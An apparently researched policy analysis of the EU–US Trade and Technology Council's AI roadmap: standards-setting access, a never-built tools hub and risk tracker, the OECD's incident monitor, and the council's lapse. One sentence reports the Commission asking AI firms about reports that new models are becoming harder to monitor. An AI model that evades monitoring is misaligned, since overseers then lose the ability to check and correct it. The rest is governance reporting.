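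In its standardisation strategy of February 2022, the Commission said it did not want companies, especially those from outside Europe, to have a decisive say in harmonised standards, because these standards have legal effects. It was mainly worried about ETSI, the telecommunications standards body, where companies are voting members. Some multinationals had more votes there than the bodies representing whole countries. In December 2022 the EU changed its rules so that only delegates of national standards bodies take the main decisions on standards that the Commission requests. The Commission sent its request for AI standards to CEN and CENELEC, where national bodies already held the votes.

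The rule applies to decisions on standards but not to drafting them, and an American company with an office in Dublin or Munich can still send an engineer to JTC 21 through the national body there. It is therefore too strong to say that foreign experts in general were excluded. However, a vote matters most when experts disagree, and the roadmap had promised support for openness and inclusiveness in standard-setting. The EU and the US could have used it to agree on how American experts would take part in the European AI work, but they announced no such agreement.

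Access has since become a problem for Europeans as well. In October 2025 the technical governing board of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to speed up the delayed AI standards. It asked JTC 21 to set up small drafting groups of already active experts, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). It also allowed a draft to be published directly after a positive enquiry, without a second vote. JTC 21 would then address the comments only in the standard's next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

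CEN and CENELEC called the measure exceptional and temporary, and said that the enquiry remained open to everyone. That is weak reassurance for a trade union or a small American firm that finds a mistake during the enquiry, because companies could already be relying on the uncorrected version. The complaint has reached the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. Her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, calls on the Commission to make the process more open.

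The Commission has also proposed replacing the 2012 regulation that governs European standard-setting. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) says the replacement includes new transparency and inclusivity requirements, and welcomes it on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology. Parliament and the member states have yet to agree on the proposal.

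### The shared hub

The group on standards and tools was also to prepare the shared hub, which would hold metrics, risk management methods and related tools. The U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council used the OECD's broad definition of "tool", which covers training materials and procedures as well as software. One suggested subject was measuring AI's good and bad effects on the environment. The council added that including a tool in the hub would not limit what either side could regulate.

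The experts first had to agree on criteria for choosing what to include. This is the difficult part, because different measures of bias can give conflicting results. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified, and the recruitment software shortlists exactly those 80 people. A measure that compares qualified applicants shows no bias, because all of them were shortlisted. But the software shortlisted 50% of all the men and only 30% of all the women. The women's rate is three-fifths of the men's, and American employment guidelines from 1978 treat anything below four-fifths as a warning sign.

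Both measures are in common use, and the transatlantic definition of bias as "differential treatment of different groups" gives no basis for choosing between them. A hub that listed both without comment would let the firm choose the one that makes it look better. The experts could have helped regulators on both sides of the Atlantic by setting selection criteria that required each entry to explain what the measure leaves out and when to use it.

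Official statements gradually stopped mentioning the hub. According to the European Commission, officials told stakeholders in early 2023 that it would come "in the longer term". At Luleå, the ministers reported progress on "tools for AI risk management" but did not mention a hub. Neither the American readout of January 2024 nor the AI passage in the joint statement of April 2024 mentions it. No public hub is known, nor are any selection criteria or the studies of existing tools that both sides had expected to support.

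### The tracker, the tests and the catalogue

The third expert group had the most ambitious task. Its risk tracker was to sort risks by context and use, drawing on data about actual incidents and harms, and to include risks that arise when AI systems interact. For example, a recruitment tool could learn to favour applications written by a particular chatbot, even if neither product is faulty on its own.

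The group was also to work on tests whose results both sides could use. The U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council wanted these tests to cover the qualities of trustworthy AI as well as accuracy, and suggested they could be used to check compliance. It acknowledged that this would be hard because AI was changing quickly, systems differed in design, and large models could behave in unplanned ways.

After ChatGPT changed the politics, the ministers at Luleå added a "special emphasis on generative AI" and announced that the experts would develop a catalogue of existing and emergent risks, including the challenges of generative AI. They did not say how the catalogue related to the tracker. A catalogue is easier to produce, since experts can write and publish it once, whereas a tracker needs staff and money for as long as it runs. The change may have been a sensible first step or an unannounced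 scaling back of the original promise.

Neither appeared. By January 2024 the G7 countries had agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. A European Commission (2024) factsheet on the council's results lists the endorsement of that code as the January meeting's AI result. Ministers had intended the roadmap's work on generative AI to complement the G7's, but for a while only the G7's work had produced a result. Regulators can't learn from a code of conduct for developers which harms are becoming more common.

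The January talks were mostly about how to govern AI, and the two sides openly acknowledged that their approaches differed, according to Agence Europe's *EU hopes to maintain EU-US Trade and Technology Council*. In April the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council reported no tracker, catalogue or joint test. It referred benchmarks and potential risks to a new dialogue in which scientists from the EU's AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute could exchange information on them.

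### The OECD's versions

The OECD now runs a public hub and a public tracker, neither of which is a product of the roadmap. The OECD's work on tools was under way before December 2022, and the roadmap states that its own hub "could augment" that work.

The OECD's Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI is close to what the two governments had in mind for the hub. It is free and online, it covers technical, procedural and educational tools, and people can submit new ones. But listing a measure does not mean that European and American officials have jointly judged it sound, so the catalogue does not help the recruitment firm choose between the two measures of bias.

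The OECD's incident monitor, launched in November 2023, does part of the tracker's job. It uses software to find news reports of AI incidents, then sorts them. In 2024 the OECD defined an AI "incident" as an event in which harm occurs and an AI "hazard" as one in which harm could plausibly occur. The transatlantic experts had left "incident" undefined.

The OECD's monitor relies on news reports, which are a skewed sample. A driverless car crash makes the news the same day, but an applicant wrongly rejected by software usually never learns why, so journalists have nothing to report and the case goes uncounted. A tracker run by two governments could have drawn on two sources that the monitor cannot get from the press: complaints to regulators and the serious incident reports that the AI Act requires from providers of high-risk systems.

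## What became of the work after April 2024

Ministers last dealt with the roadmap at the sixth TTC ministerial, in Leuven, Belgium, on 4 and 5 April 2024. They released the second edition of the terminology list and brought in two new bodies, the European AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute. The AI Office is part of the Commission and supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. The Institute was part of NIST and tested advanced models, but had no regulatory powers.

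### The Leuven dialogue

The leaders of the two bodies had already briefed each other on their mandates. At Leuven, according to the joint statement, the bodies committed to a dialogue in which their scientists would share information on benchmarks, potential risks and future technological trends. Ministers expected the dialogue to help carry out the roadmap, which they called "essential to minimize divergence" between the two systems of AI governance. In its summary of the meeting, the European Commission presented the dialogue as the only new result on AI and left out the terminology list.

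Handing over the work made sense because the roadmap had given its expert groups no budget, whereas both new bodies had staff and already worked on benchmarks and risks. But the new bodies concentrated on the most capable general-purpose models, so a recruitment firm choosing a measure of bias could expect little help from them.

The two bodies held a technical dialogue in Washington in July 2024 on subjects that included ways of marking AI-generated content. That November, the American institute hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco, with the European Commission among the members. The network was separate from the roadmap, but their work overlapped because the network's members wanted to compare their methods of testing models and run some tests together. This overlap made a separate transatlantic channel less necessary.

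### The American change of course

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Three days later, he ordered federal agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order and to undo anything that stood in the way of American leadership in AI.

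The AI Safety Institute was the AI Office's partner in the Leuven dialogue. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center still tests models, especially for dangers to national security, and makes voluntary agreements with companies. It must now also defend American technology against burdensome foreign regulation, including rules like those the AI Office enforces.

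The new policy also affects the NIST AI RMF. The White House's list of references to remove does not include the framework's definition of risk, but it does include diversity, equity and inclusion, which is closely related to fairness, one of the qualities in the joint definition of trustworthy AI. If NIST drops or narrows that quality in its revision, the American half of the joint definition will no longer match the definition used in the United States.

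### The AI Act's new timetable

The EU kept its AI Act but changed the timetable. The Act's bans took effect in February 2025, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. Most duties for high-risk systems were due in August 2026. In late 2025 the Commission proposed to delay most of the rules on the use of AI, while insisting that it would enforce the Act, according to *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (Calcara and Meyers, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE.

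The main duties for high-risk systems such as recruitment software now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than originally planned. From that day, for example, a public hospital must assess the effects on job applicants' fundamental rights before it screens them with such software. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is collecting comments on the form for this assessment until 15 January 2027.

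The rules for general-purpose models are already in use. According to reporting that Uuk summarises, in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. A joint risk tracker would have needed this kind of information. Under the Act, companies give it to the Commission, and the US government has no automatic right to see it.

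### The council lapsed

The TTC has held no ministerial since Leuven, and it lapsed without any known decision by either side to end it. It had met six times in under three years, or roughly every six months, and at least one more meeting should have taken place in late 2024 or early 2025, according to *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump* (2025), a paper from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM).

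The Council of the EU's *EU relations with the United States*, last reviewed on 1 July 2026, describes a joint Energy Council as a forum for cooperation but does not mention the TTC. Ministers still discuss transatlantic trade. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, joined EU trade ministers by video to do so on 30 November 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs Council (Trade)* (2026), but this was part of an ordinary meeting of EU ministers.

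In March 2025 PISM set out three scenarios for the council, which events have since tested:

| Scenario | Likelihood in March 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings stop, without a formal end | Most likely | Happened |
| The council continues in a reduced role, on uncontroversial topics or new American priorities | Moderately likely | Did not happen |
| The council becomes more important | Least likely | Did not happen |

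The institute predicted the result correctly, and its reasoning was good. Abolishing the council would have required a formal step, and the Trump administration had little reason to take one against a body few voters had heard of. The forecast was not very difficult, since the council had already missed a meeting.

PISM's middle scenario was less accurate in its details. PISM thought the council might survive by concentrating on shared interests such as secure supply chains. The two sides did later cooperate on supply chains, but not through the council.

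### Why it lapsed

The change of administration is the obvious explanation. Before the election, Brattberg (2024) warned in *Adaptation or Atrophy?*, a paper for Germany's Bertelsmann Stiftung, that Trump officials might see the council as "a relic of the Biden era" and prefer to deal with individual member states. The timing fits only in part, because Biden was still president when the autumn 2024 meeting did not take place. However, Brattberg had expected a quiet period between the European elections in June and the American one in November, so one missed meeting is weak evidence that the council was already failing. Nearly two years of silence under Trump is much stronger evidence that the new government did not want it.

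The council had also produced little that its supporters could defend. A review by the Washington think tank CEPA and the Wilfried Martens Centre in Brussels, based on more than a dozen interviews, found the council's concrete outputs "minimal". Most were dialogues, principles and roadmaps, and the review listed the Joint Roadmap among them. Neither side had put one person in charge, which blurred responsibility. Summits every six months produced a rush of small announcements and left little time to think before preparations began for the next one.

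Brattberg agreed that the schedule put unrealistic pressure on the working groups, and added that companies and civil society had gradually disengaged because they had few real chances to contribute. Brattberg still counted the roadmap among the council's significant achievements, as a step towards a unified approach to AI governance. This assessment is too generous, because the roadmap had so far produced only a glossary.

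The council would probably have survived under a Democratic president, but in a smaller form. Some Democrats also thought it inefficient, according to PISM, and observers expected a review if Kamala Harris won. Brattberg expected a second Biden term to bring fewer working groups, fewer ministerial meetings and more attention to economic security. These weaknesses explain why the council was easy to drop, but they would probably not have ended it on their own.

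The council also had not stopped the Biden administration from surprising its allies. The administration's "AI diffusion rule" sorted countries into tiers for access to advanced AI chips and put Poland, Portugal, Greece and the Baltic states, among others, under stricter licensing than their EU partners. Calcara and Meyers call this probably the lowest point in transatlantic relations on AI. European leaders feared that the rule would obstruct chip trade within the EU's single market. The Trump administration withdrew it, although for the sake of American industry.

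The dispute over EU digital rules may be partly to blame. Even under Biden, the EU repeatedly refused American requests to negotiate in the council over the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, its laws on online platforms and on the largest technology companies. The council still met six times, so the dispute alone cannot explain what happened. It became harder to set aside under Trump, when Elon Musk, owner of the platform X and then an influential supporter of the president, was personally fighting the EU over the Digital Services Act.

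The change mattered particularly for the roadmap, which sought agreement on measurement and left the law aside. That approach appeals to governments that want to manage AI's risks but disagree about how. It offers less to a government that sees much of the regulation as the problem.

The dispute over Greenland came too late to explain why the work lapsed, but it has made the work harder to revive. Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust*, describes the White House's failed attempt to annex the territory in early 2026 as a turning point for European officials. Scott finds that the two sides' policies are moving closer, for instance on children's online safety and Google's app store, but considers cooperation in such areas impossible for now because neither side can publicly admit how much they agree.

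### The channels that replaced it

None of the newer EU–US channels has taken up the roadmap's work. The joint statement of 21 August 2025 is mainly about tariffs, and its main reference to AI is the EU's stated intention to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. It has a general passage on cooperation between standards bodies but no programme on AI standards or AI risk. The EU carried out its side of the tariff deal with two regulations in June 2026. In February 2026 the two sides had also announced plans for a partnership with Japan on critical minerals (European Commission, United States and Japan, *Advancing Economic Security*, 2026).

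The main new forum is Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to data centres, and to keep China from controlling parts of it. A few EU member states joined on their own. Others feared that Washington would use the initiative to divide Europe, and wanted a firmer reference to European unity before the EU joined, according to Agence Europe's *EU member states set to authorise Commission*. The European Commission has since signed for the whole EU, according to its 25 June announcement, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

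On the same day, the United States launched a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a Pax Silica summit in Washington. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026). The roadmap had started from risk, so this came close to reversing the American position in 2022.

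The United States also offered the EU a separate AI partnership that month. The one-page draft covered "pro-innovation" regulation, joint development and export of AI technology, and investment, according to American press reports cited in *美国据称寻求与欧盟建立AI伙伴关系，聚焦监管协调与供应链安全*, an article by 李 on a Chinese financial news site. Some member states worried that Washington would use the partnership to promote its own AI products.

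Europeans had a new reason to worry about dependence, because American authorities had just forced Anthropic to block access to its latest models on national security grounds. At the G7 summit on 17 June, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen responded that the two sides "need to be strong partners in AI", Hürriyet Daily News reported in *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*. EU officials went to Washington to discuss the restrictions. Those talks were about whether Europeans could use a model at all, rather than how to measure its risks.

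Definitions caused trouble again in November, when the United States tried to turn Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact. EU countries objected to vague definitions, the terminology on superintelligence, and the risk to their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). A joint glossary is supposed to settle such disputes before countries have to sign an agreement.

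Ten countries, including Britain, Japan and India, signed the resulting San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* lists neither the EU nor any member state among the signatories. The declaration is a lot like the TTC's work in form, with five working groups, shared definitions and no legal obligations. But the definitions cover sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure that the signatories want to protect from theft or attack, and would not help anyone decide whether recruitment software treats applicants fairly.

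The EU has meanwhile looked elsewhere for partners on AI risk. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, promised to keep seeking an international agreement despite American resistance. She is pursuing it through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

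The EU saw a new opening in November, after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. In von der Leyen's view, the EU could now raise the worldwide governance of AI with American legislators, though this would take time. Congress can pass laws and hold hearings, but the EU still needs the administration to send NIST's scientists to a joint expert group.

### What might still be feasible

Calcara and Meyers consider a grand agreement on AI out of reach for now. They give three reasons: American policy is unpredictable, EU countries disagree about China, and Washington pays too little attention to its allies' interests. In the long run they favour a "club" of democracies with strong AI industries, which could include Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. For the present they recommend smaller steps:

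- regular policy dialogue, formal or informal, so that neither side surprises the other;
- joint scenario planning and risk assessments, to identify AI security risks and the tools for dealing with them;
- more contact with companies, so that officials know what the technology can do;
- cooperation on related products where interests are closer, such as older types of chip, which both sides fear China will sell in overwhelming quantities.

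Of the items on this list, the joint risk assessments most resemble the roadmap. They would be narrower than the planned tracker, since they concern national security and leave out most everyday harms, such as unfair rejection by recruitment software. They would also be easier to start, because a few officials could assess one risk together without first building a public database or agreeing on a definition for every kind of AI.

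Calcara and Meyers also give a reason Washington might return to the roadmap's subjects. They expect export controls, which work best on hardware, to become less effective as AI capabilities spread through models and software. In their view, cooperation on standards, monitoring and the use of AI systems would then matter more. Brattberg had suggested protecting such cooperation from elections by moving it from ministers to agencies. The renaming of the AI Safety Institute shows the limits of that idea, because a new government can also change an agency's mission.
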